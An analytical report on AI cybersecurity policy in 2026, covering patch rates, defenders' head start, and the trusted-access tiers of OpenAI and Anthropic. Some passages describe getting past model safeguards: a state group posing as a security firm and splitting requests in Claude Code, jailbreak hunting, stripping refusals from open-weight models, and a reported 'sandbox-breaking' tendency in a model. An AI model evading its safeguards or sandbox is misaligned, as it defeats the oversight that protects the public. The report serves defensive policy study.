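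The 26,153 findings came from Anthropic's open-source scan and did not include the flaws that partners found in their own systems. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls them candidates, meaning every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone reviewed it. Most were still unchecked, and some will turn out to be false alarms. More importantly, only about a tenth had been reported to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they don't know about.

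The 0.8% is therefore a fair measure of how far the whole process had got, from discovery to repair, but not of how quickly maintainers work. It may also be too low. Garrity counted entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, but the company's dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, and he could not reconcile the two. With 421 patches, the share rises to 1.6%.

Garrity also pointed out that Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed, and took this as a reason to doubt the company's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. The number of withdrawals is weak evidence against that claim, because Anthropic withdraws an entry when the finding was wrong, but also when it duplicates a known problem or somebody edits its details.

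Later counts give a better idea of the pace. On 22 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed that Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, the same dashboard showed 5,087 reported vulnerabilities and 629 known patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share of reported vulnerabilities with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%.

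Maintainers were patching about 100 flaws a month. In November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch, so at that pace patching them would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing new. This corresponds to a repair rate of about 2% a month in the calculation with 1,000 flaws.

The real rate is probably somewhat higher. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the fix by scanning the code. Many of the reports were also recent. But the company attributes the low number partly to the strain on maintainers. In May it acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on an already overloaded system, and that several maintainers were short-staffed. Some had asked it to slow down.

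Human work was the bottleneck at every stage. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, check that no fix exists, write a clear report, design a patch and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that had been patched, since maintainers had fixed just 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then.

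Organisations that repair their own code can move much faster. Firefox's developers needed only a single release to fix all 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found. Within three weeks of Claude Security's launch, customers had used an older public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this speed to the companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

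Glasswing's partners may therefore have repaired a much larger share of their flaws than open-source maintainers did. But Help Net Security does not report how many of the 129,000 were repaired, so it is impossible to tell how much safer the partners became.

A patch also protects only the users who install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, and it warns that users may not have installed it. Those who haven't may be in more danger than before, since attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

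### How long attackers go without an equivalent

The release of an equivalent open-weight model would end the head start most completely. AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months by comparing the release dates of models with similar ability. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, in November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

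The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's security capability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which supports the shorter lag.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that it cannot predict from this estimate whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The gap is clearest in exploit writing. On ExploitBench, CAISI found that Mythos Preview completed 57% of the steps towards a full exploit and GLM-5.2 completed 21%.

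In June, Anthropic itself gave a longer forecast, expecting many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Later that month, leaders from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

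The head start can also end before an open-weight equivalent appears. An attacker may bypass the safeguards on another company's closed model, or gain unauthorised access to the restricted model itself, as happened with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was publicly available by the time of CAISI's tests, and with its safeguards off it solved slightly more of one set of security puzzles than Mythos Preview. It was weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, completing 41% of the steps on ExploitBench. For some kinds of attack, Glasswing's partners therefore had very little lead over anyone who could bypass OpenAI's safeguards.

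The table uses the same 1,000 hypothetical flaws as before and adds the 2% rate from Anthropic's open-source scan. The four-month and seven-month columns show the low and high ends of AISI's range.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Open after 4 months | After 5 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 922 | 904 | 868 | 817 |
| 10% | 656 | 590 | 478 | 349 |
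| 30% | 240 | 168 | 82 | 28 |

At the rate open-source projects fix flaws, a seven-month head start is little better than a four-month one, because most flaws remain unfixed either way. But a company that fixes 30% of its flaws a month gains a lot from the extra three months.

Even normal practice in the security industry uses up much of the head start. Researchers usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days after discovering it, or for about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. If the head start lasts four months, a maintainer who takes the full 90 days leaves users one month to install the patch.

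### Saxe's case for opening closed models widely

If attackers will soon have capable models anyway, a developer could open its best model to all defenders now instead of to a few hundred. Joshua Saxe (2026) argues for this in *Restrictive AI cyber policy*, proposing that developers offer advanced security capabilities widely in closed models and rely on monitoring, abuse detection and quick response.

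Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks defenders would gain more than attackers from wide access because there are far more defenders, they have more computing power, and they can check their software before they release it. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods, so a better model would not add much to what the team can do.

He thinks restriction mostly affects defenders rather than attackers. Serious attackers avoid closed models because the developer's staff may notice and block them. They can instead take an open-weight model that is a few months older, remove its refusals and train it further for attacks. Defenders are more likely to want the closed model, and they have to wait for permission to use it.

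He adds that the expected crisis had not arrived by July 2026. Attackers were using AI mainly for familiar work such as writing deceptive emails and researching their targets. Figures from VulnCheck are consistent with his account. In an August interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that the number of reported flaws had risen sharply but that the number attackers exploited was not growing from year to year.

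That finding fits Saxe's view, but one would also expect a flat number if restriction was working and attackers still lacked an equivalent model. VulnCheck's report covered the first half of 2026, and less than three months of that period came after Glasswing's launch.

In May, Anthropic had already raised the main objection to proposals like Saxe's when it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos Preview. Monitoring also comes too late once an attacker has a working exploit.

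The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 is evidence against Saxe's claim that capable attackers avoid closed models, though it is only one case. The group behind it was capable and worked through Claude Code, a monitored product.

The repair figures give some support to both sides. They favour wide access because repairs are fastest when organisations fix their own code, and if only a few hundred organisations have the best model, only they can use it to do that. But wide access also produces more reports for volunteers who already can't keep up, and the flaws nobody has time to fix mainly help attackers, because everyone can find them.

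Anthropic has moved part of the way towards Saxe's position. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, blocks dual-use security work, but Claude Security gives far more defenders the benefit of the model without letting them ask it for exploits. It is less useful to penetration testers, who often need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Overall, the evidence supports wide access to tools for finding and repairing flaws in one's own code. The evidence for wide access to exploit writing is weaker, because that is where Mythos Preview had its largest lead and where a monitoring failure does the most harm.

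Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help attackers, but he thinks it is more dangerous for companies in democratic countries to run Chinese models that can execute commands on their servers. This proposal would shorten defenders' head start, and his case for closed models does not depend on it.

### Biology has no patch to install

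The argument for giving defenders a head start applies poorly to biology, where models can also help with dangerous work such as making a virus more harmful. A developer might consider giving vaccine researchers early access, but the weakness is in people's bodies, and nobody can fix it with a software update.

Researchers would have to develop a vaccine or drug, test it on volunteers, manufacture it and get it to millions of people. Britain first authorised a COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published that January. That was exceptionally fast, and researchers knew exactly which virus they were fighting. A head start of 4 to 7 months would end before they had a vaccine against even one known threat.

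Finding more threats is also less useful in biology than in software. Given a list of 1,000 software flaws, developers can repair them, and most of the repairs are small. Defending against each of 1,000 ways to make a virus more dangerous would take a great deal of work, and the list would be a serious danger if it leaked.

Some defences don't depend on knowing the particular threat. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders more carefully, and health authorities can store protective equipment and test waste water for unusual infections. A few months' warning would help with all of these, but defenders can do most of them without a model that gives detailed help with dangerous viruses, so there is less reason to give them one early.

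Restrictions in biology would therefore have to last years to give defenders the advantage that months can give them in software. Open-weight models make that difficult. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and security tasks, and that it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested.

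## Who qualifies as a defender

OpenAI and Anthropic run trusted access programmes, which give verified users model capabilities that the companies block for the public. Each programme has several access tiers, each with its own entry conditions and permissions. The company has to judge each applicant, usually a stranger, from a form and some documents.

### What a developer can check

A developer can check who applicants are, what work they do, whether they have permission to test the systems they have in mind, and whether they can keep other people from using their access. For example, if a penetration tester wants to examine a dental company's appointment software, the developer can check that the company has given permission. Nobody can check in advance what applicants will do with the model.

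| Question | Evidence she could offer | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Who is she? | A passport, a live photograph, her firm's entry in the company register | That she means well, since criminals also have passports and can register companies |
| What work does she do? | Professional certificates, public credit for flaws she reported, old test reports | That she does nothing else with the same skills |
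| May she test these systems? | A contract or written permission from her client | That the client owns the systems, or that she will stay within the agreed limits |
| Can she keep the tool secure? | An auditor's certificate, a signed statement about how her staff log in | That the statement is true, or that no colleague will misuse the account |

The developer can infer little about the other questions from a good answer to one. A respected researcher may not have permission to test a particular bank. The bank itself may be allowed to test its own systems but protect its passwords poorly.

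An identity check is useful mainly because it makes users traceable. The state-sponsored group that misused Claude Code in 2025 only had to tell the model that it was a security firm. If Anthropic had checked the group's identity, the group would have needed a registered company and somebody willing to show a passport. A government could arrange both, but the requirement would deter many ordinary criminals.

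Permission to test a system is the hardest thing to check because it changes with every job. A developer usually approves an applicant once, but a tester may work for 30 clients in a year. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) says wider access depends on stronger confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

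### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI now runs its Trusted Access for Cyber programme under the name Daybreak. It has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and writing exploits.

An individual can apply only for Blue. OpenAI sets out these steps:

1. The applicant, who must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, turns on stricter account security and registers two sign-in methods. One must be a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity when she logs in.
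2. She saves her recovery keys and signs in again.
3. She verifies her identity.
4. She chooses which physical key to use for Daybreak and checks the result.

Completing every step does not guarantee approval. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described both tiers as available to approved individuals. By November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although OpenAI said some might have it "as an exception".

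An organisation starts by filling in a form. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-checking company Persona then emails the organisation's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI checks eligibility and suitability itself, and decides separately on Blue and Red. By late November, businesses could apply from inside OpenAI's products. Any employee could start the application, but an administrator had to approve and submit it. Governments had a separate route.

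OpenAI says it considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. It listed the same factors in June, before it created Blue and Red. It does not say how it weighs them or what record is good enough. The last factor probably favours someone who maintains widely used software over an equally honest person who protects one dental practice.

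The only figure for the programme's size is vague. In April, The Standard carried a news agency report that the programme covered "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams". This may be OpenAI's target rather than the number it had already accepted.

In August, OpenAI did not let refused applicants try again or appeal. By November, it let some people try again, but its support staff still could not overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also does not offer Daybreak in every region.

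Some people also lost access after OpenAI approved them. During the summer, the company found a fault in its verification process, removed the affected individual accounts from Daybreak Blue and apologised. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person reports losing access this way after more than a month and then failing the new check. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi reports being a certified bug bounty hunter, someone who earns rewards for reporting flaws, who could not pass the identity check. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another user reports passing Persona's check but not OpenAI's, and says Anthropic verified them immediately.

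Nobody has confirmed these accounts, and people with no complaint rarely post. But if the last one is accurate, the two companies reached opposite conclusions about the same person.

### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026. The old version had one tier and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, while access to Mythos went through Project Glasswing. The new version covers all three model families and has three tiers. Defense Access is for defensive work, Red Team Access adds authorised attacks, and Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls.

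According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an organisation sends one application, through an owner or administrator of its account. It gives its legal name, address and business registration number. The person applying shows an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The applicant then describes the security work, confirms certain security measures and accepts the terms. Nobody can edit the application after sending it.

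Defense Access has few requirements. News reports, including CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, describe eligible individuals as researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. In its instructions, Anthropic asks applicants to describe their work but does not say how many vulnerability reports count as a record.

Anthropic asks for different evidence from different applicants for Red Team Access. A red team imitates attackers to test an organisation's defences.

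| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| A company's own red team | Proof of a security programme, such as an auditor's certificate; the team's name, leader and size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and either professional certificates, public work or an edited test report |
| A government red team | The same, without the proof of a security programme |
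| A testing firm | One item in the firm's name: a recent credit for a published vulnerability, a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of security response teams), or authority to issue the catalogue numbers of vulnerabilities |
| A smaller firm with none of these | At least a year's registration, public information about its services, two testers with certificates, and an edited contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |

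Testing firms have to prove the least about permission, although their business is attacking other people's systems. Only in-house and government teams must confirm that somebody approves each test. The programme's rules forbid unauthorised tests, and a firm needs further approval before it works for clients. For that approval, Anthropic asks how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It does not ask for proof that the customers own the systems the firm will test.

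A firm credited with finding a single recent vulnerability can skip all four requirements in the last row. The credit is good evidence of skill, because somebody outside the firm has accepted the finding, but it is not evidence of how the firm treats its clients' systems. Anthropic does not promise to approve everyone who has the right documents.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems, and must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power station is not enough by itself. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

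Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though by early December heavy demand had slowed Red Team reviews. It has no target for Specialized Access. An organisation that qualifies for a lower tier can use that tier while it waits for a decision on a higher one, and a refused applicant can apply again after seven days. Individuals can't apply for either of the higher tiers.

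Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers who need the biology abilities it blocks for the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists this programme and the one for security work as routes to the same model. Approval for security work does not loosen the biology safeguards, which makes sense because a penetration tester has no need for detailed help with viruses. A developer could check a biologist's identity, work and security much as it checks a tester's. Permission would mean something different, though, because a company can agree to an attack on its own server, but nobody can consent for everyone a dangerous virus might infect. The nearest equivalent is approval from the biologist's institution or a safety regulator.

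### Invitation or published rules

Anthropic originally chose most of Glasswing's members itself. Fortune (2026) describes the project as invite-only, although open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Organisations outside the project therefore couldn't tell whether similar ones had been admitted, or why.

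A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI objected to this way of choosing, saying it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed verifying users by more automated and objective means.

OpenAI was right that enrolling large numbers of users by hand is impractical. Cybersecurity Dive concluded that Anthropic could never manually enrol the hundreds of thousands of users it expected to need such models. At Glasswing's early pace of about 150 new members in eight weeks, reaching even 100,000 would take more than a century.

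It is less clear whether central choice is appropriate. Staff who pick members individually can consider how many people depend on an organisation, and attackers can't prepare the right documents for unpublished requirements. But staff tend to pick organisations they already know, and those they overlook have nothing to appeal against. With published rules, unknown applicants can prepare and outsiders can spot unfair conditions, but attackers also learn exactly what to obtain.

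OpenAI still decides centrally who gets access under its own programme. It judges each applicant by broad factors, and in the same April announcement it limited its new GPT-5.4-Cyber model to the programme's highest tiers. Some individuals hold Daybreak Red as an exception, but nobody can apply for that exception. Anthropic's list of documents for Red Team Access is now closer to a published rule than anything OpenAI has produced for Daybreak Red.

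Anthropic's earlier invitations still affect access, however. Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new approval for the models they already used, while newcomers have to prove they need that tier. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over work like Glasswing. That body could also choose who takes part, which would answer part of OpenAI's objection, but Anthropic still ran the programme itself in October.

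Published rules suit the lower tiers, where there are many applicants and each can do limited harm. Case-by-case decisions are easier to justify for a few dozen organisations that test power grids, if the developer gives its reasons.

### Hard cases

A researcher might have reported 40 serious flaws under a pseudonym because a company once threatened to sue her. Both developers would let her stay anonymous to the public, but she would have to give them her real name. Anthropic also tells applicants that the name on their evidence must match the name it is verifying, so it might not accept her reports as evidence. She could prove that the pseudonym is hers by posting a code from the account she used for the reports, but Anthropic's instructions do not include this option.

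Even with her record accepted, she could get only the lowest tier. A year-old firm with two certified testers can apply for Red Team Access, although she may be more skilled and careful than either of them. Excluding individuals is partly justified because an organisation can run background checks and control its employees' computers. But the distinction also depends partly on paperwork, since she could register a company and report her next flaw in its name, which would give her one of the documents Anthropic accepts from testing firms.

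A small hospital can easily prove its identity and clearly has a right to protect its own network. Nex Panamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's announcement, lists regional hospitals among those eligible for Defense Access. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* adds that the promise of a quick answer does not guarantee approval. But the hospital may have nobody who can meet the security conditions or use the model, so it would probably hire a firm.

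Anthropic allows this if the firm gets approval for client work, which takes about a week. OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak approval excludes security services for customers, and OpenAI directs firms that provide them to a separate partner programme. Selection by invitation would have served the hospital worse, because it is too small to have been an obvious choice for Glasswing, even after Anthropic added healthcare organisations in June.

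A penetration tester with a dishonest client can pass every check. Suppose a client hires her to attack a server that it claims to own but that belongs to a competitor. She has a genuine passport, good certificates and a signed contract. Both programmes forbid the test, but neither application would reveal the client's lie. If she has promised in writing to attack only authorised systems, the developer can remove her after the competitor complains, but that is too late to prevent the damage.

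OpenAI's example from May shows how much depends on the initial approval. A user asked for an attack on a live web address without offering proof of permission. The model with ordinary trusted access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for users it had checked more closely, wrote the attack and tried it on a local copy.

A developer could ask for proof of ownership before each test, for example by having the client place a file with an agreed code on the server. This would catch a client with no access to the machine, but not one who had already broken in, because the file only proves control of the server. It would also slow down every test for honest clients.

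A state agency with a known identity and skilled staff can still be hard to classify as a defender if it also carries out attacks. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, protects American government networks and also spies on foreign ones. GovConWire, relaying other news reports, says that the agency got Mythos through Project Glasswing, and that a US official described its use as authorised testing of internal networks. It is unclear which of its jobs the NSA will use the model for.

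"Authorised" can also mean either permitted by the agency's own national law or approved by someone with authority over the target system. An attack on a foreign ministry might be lawful in the first sense even though the ministry has not agreed to it. Anthropic's rule for government red teams requires the second kind of approval, which would rule out spying. Unless the developer can see what the agency does with the model, it has to trust the agency to follow this rule. Approving the agency's defensive staff separately would reduce the risk, but they could still pass an exploit to colleagues outside the defensive team.

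### How strict the checks should be

A stricter check on applicants, like a stricter classifier, stops more legitimate users as well as more malicious ones. In an invented example, 50 of 10,000 applicants are malicious and the rest are legitimate. A moderate check that rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the legitimate ones would admit 5 malicious users and turn away 995 legitimate ones.

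Malicious applicants are so rare that about 96% of the people the screening rejects are honest, even though it judges nine in ten applicants correctly. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that someone is an attacker.

A strict check might reject 98% of the malicious applicants but also 40% of the legitimate ones. It would admit only 1 malicious user and turn away 3,980 legitimate ones. The choice between the checks depends on how much harm one malicious user can do, measured in units of the loss from turning away one legitimate user.

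| Check | Malicious users admitted | Legitimate users turned away | Total loss if each malicious user does 10 units of harm | If 100 units | If 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Moderate | 5 | 995 | 1,045 | 1,495 | 5,995 |
| Strict | 1 | 3,980 | 3,990 | 4,080 | 4,980 |

Admitting everyone is best at 10 units, the moderate check at 100, and the strict check at 1,000. The moderate check stops 45 malicious users but turns away 995 legitimate ones, so it becomes worthwhile at about 22 units. The strict check stops only 4 more malicious users and turns away another 2,985 legitimate ones, so it is better than the moderate check only above about 746 units.

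Developers have good reason to offer tiers of access, because a user who can only analyse malicious software can do less harm than one who can get a working attack on a hardened browser. The developer can therefore admit the first user on weaker evidence. Quickly noticing abuse and closing the account also limits harm, so better monitoring allows looser checks on applicants, except where one exploit is enough to do most of the damage.

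The result also depends on how many applicants are malicious. If only 5 of the 10,000 were, the moderate check would become worthwhile at about 222 units instead of 22.

Letting everyone rejected by the moderate check try once more would also change the results. If the odds stayed the same, the check would turn away about 100 legitimate applicants instead of 995, but admit 9 or 10 malicious ones instead of 5. In practice the odds would change, because someone with a forged passport will probably fail again, while an honest applicant with a blurred photograph will probably pass. Second attempts are therefore a better option than these figures indicate, which counts against OpenAI's refusal in August to allow any.

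Neither company's programme rules or 2026 expansion announcements include approval rates, rejection rates or the number of approved users caught misusing a model. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether either programme is too strict or too loose. The forum complaints suggest that wrongful refusals happen, but they don't show how often. Even the share of refused applicants who succeed on a second attempt would help, because a high share would mean that the first check was turning away many people the developer was willing to trust.

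## What each access tier allows

An access tier for a model consists of permissions, conditions and monitoring. The permissions determine which of a user's requests the model will answer. The conditions are what users must do to keep their access, such as signing in with a physical key, and the monitoring lets the developer detect misuse.

Moving up a tier gives a user more permissions, but doesn't by itself make the model better at finding flaws. When a model finishes jobs it used to refuse, a penetration tester may mistake her new permissions for a more capable model. Anthropic's three tiers all include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so a user can change permissions and models separately. OpenAI reserves some models for its highest tier, so a user who moves up to it often gets new permissions and a new model together.

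### Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, Anthropic launched two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for restricted access. It gave Mythos first to Project Glasswing's members, with the security safeguards lifted.

Fable's classifiers check for requests about cyber security, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train another model on Claude's answers (distillation). When they flag a request, Anthropic sends it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. If the dental company's programmer asks Fable to prove that one patient can open another's invoice, she may get her answer from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards also block the request. A thief who sends the same request gets only what he could already have gotten from Opus 4.8.

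Anthropic tested the classifiers with the fallback to Opus turned off, and Fable made no progress on tasks that involved attacking systems, though nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. The outsiders found none in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks preventing them all is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can notice an attacker in time.

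The fallback worked much the same way in November, when Anthropic released version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that flagged biology requests now went to the newer Opus 5, but flagged security requests still went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 by then, so a defender whose security request was flagged got a model further behind the newest ones than she would have in June.

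### One request at OpenAI's three levels

In May 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public, gave verified defenders the same model with looser safeguards, and gave a smaller group a variant called GPT-5.5-Cyber. It published examples of how each of the three would answer the same request.

In one example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, with written instructions. A defender might want this to check that a patch works. With the public version, either a classifier flags the conversation or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a program that checks whether a site runs a vulnerable version. With trusted access, the model writes the exploit, the instructions and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

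Only GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the attack when the user goes on to name a live web address as the target.

OpenAI intended trusted access for reviewing code, judging the severity of flaws, analysing malicious software and checking patches. It still blocked requests for help with stealing credentials, hiding in a network, keeping a foothold there, deploying malicious software and exploiting other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for authorised penetration testing and similar work.

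OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as "primarily trained to be more permissive" and did not expect it to beat the ordinary model on every security test. In June it released a more capable version to about 30 partners. CyberMaterial reports that this version reproduced 85.6% of the known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym test, compared with 81.8% for the preview.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI replaced these levels in August with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the separate safeguards that screen security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still has its refusal training. For Red, OpenAI trained another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less.

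OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced attack work, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login.

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference to requests of this kind, because the model itself refuses them. Blue helps with defensive work that the separate safeguards would have interrupted, which this test doesn't cover. The test also measures whether a model responds, not whether its exploit works.

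In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber provided it. A thief could use the tool to take over someone's accounts, and a red team could use it to show a company what it would lose if someone broke into an employee's laptop. In May, OpenAI said that trusted access did not unlock credential theft. At the Red level, OpenAI relies much more on the user having permission.

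GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on one test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, but Sol with Blue access did better on ExploitBench under the standard limits. Sol also scored higher at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, partly because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports.

### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

The public version of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could review code for security flaws but blocked requests to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fortune (2026) reports that the small group with full access included the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name from its trusted access programme. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the safeguards struck the right balance.

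OpenAI also created an access level below the ordinary public one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company flags as possibly high-risk. Nobody applies for this level, and a defender whose work looks suspicious could be placed on it.

Shao's (2026) *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first for a small number of approved customers. Those customers were in Daybreak Red. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model outperforms Astra on most security tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". OpenAI bases this claim on internal tests. If it is right, these customers get a more capable model as well as permission to do more.

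The new model came with tighter conditions, including extra account security and more frequent checks with OpenAI during high-risk work. OpenAI also trained it to stay within the limits that researchers set for a test. This guards against the model going beyond the test and accessing somebody else's server, but not against a researcher who sets dishonest limits.

Some security researchers complained that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed. The August figures support this complaint for writing exploits. A Blue user who asked GPT-5.6 Sol for advanced attack work would have received almost nothing, while an attacker with a modified open-weight model would have faced no refusals, though the model might have been less capable.

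### Anthropic's three tiers

Users don't need any of Anthropic's three tiers for everyday work such as reviewing code, patching known problems or finding flaws in their own source code.

| Tier | Work it permits | Limit on users | Main security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | None by default | A second sign-in step; access keys for software replaced at least every seven days |
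| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | 75 | Stronger sign-in, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight controls, and research into the most severe techniques | 25 | The same, plus a single company sign-in and malware protection on managed devices |

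Anthropic prohibits the following in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent.

Most of these would not be part of an honest security test. Denial-of-service attacks are an exception, since a bank might reasonably hire someone to find out how much traffic its website can handle. The last item catches only people who admit what they are doing.

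Even with Red Team Access, the safeguards can stop a user mid-task if she tries to deploy ransomware or test a high-risk safety system. Specialized Access has the fewest such blocks. Anthropic warns that in all three tiers, its safeguards may wrongly block work that the tier allows.

An administrator decides which employees get access. For the two higher tiers, she can add only members of the team named in the application. If she adds more people than the limit allows, every part of the organisation using the tier loses access to it until she removes someone. Small firms on Anthropic's Team plan have less control because Defense Access applies to every user, including people who do no security work, although Anthropic recommends giving such people no special access.

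A testing firm with the further approval for client work can have its staff use Claude and give clients finished work that the staff have reviewed. It cannot yet sell a product that lets customers give the model their own instructions, because Anthropic has not checked those customers.

### A test of the tiers

Anthropic tested how much difference the tiers make by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt each of ten CyScenarioBench challenges five times. The benchmark measures whether a model can plan and carry out a network attack in several stages. Help Net Security reported the results.

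| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts that failed without a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme access | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 | 16 |

Without programme access, the safeguards stopped every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped most attempts at some point. This is roughly what the tier should do, since it doesn't permit penetration testing, but four complete attacks still got through.

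With Red Team Access, the model succeeded 68% of the time. Anthropic separately reports a score of 67.6% for Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark without safeguards. If the two scores are comparable, a red team can use practically all of the model's ability on these tasks, and the 16 failures reflect the limits of that ability.

The results are good evidence that the settings work as intended on straightforward requests, but much weaker evidence about determined misuse, because nothing in Help Net Security's account suggests that anyone disguised the requests or split them into innocent-looking pieces, as the group that misused Claude Code in 2025 did.

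The sample is also small. If one attempt in 20 got through, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing 50 blocks in a row. At that rate, an attacker would have a 90% chance of at least one success in 45 tries, unless Anthropic closed the account first. The uncertainty is greater still because the 50 attempts covered only ten challenges, and attempts at the same challenge tend to have the same result. The four successes under Defense Access might all have come from one challenge that the classifiers handled badly.

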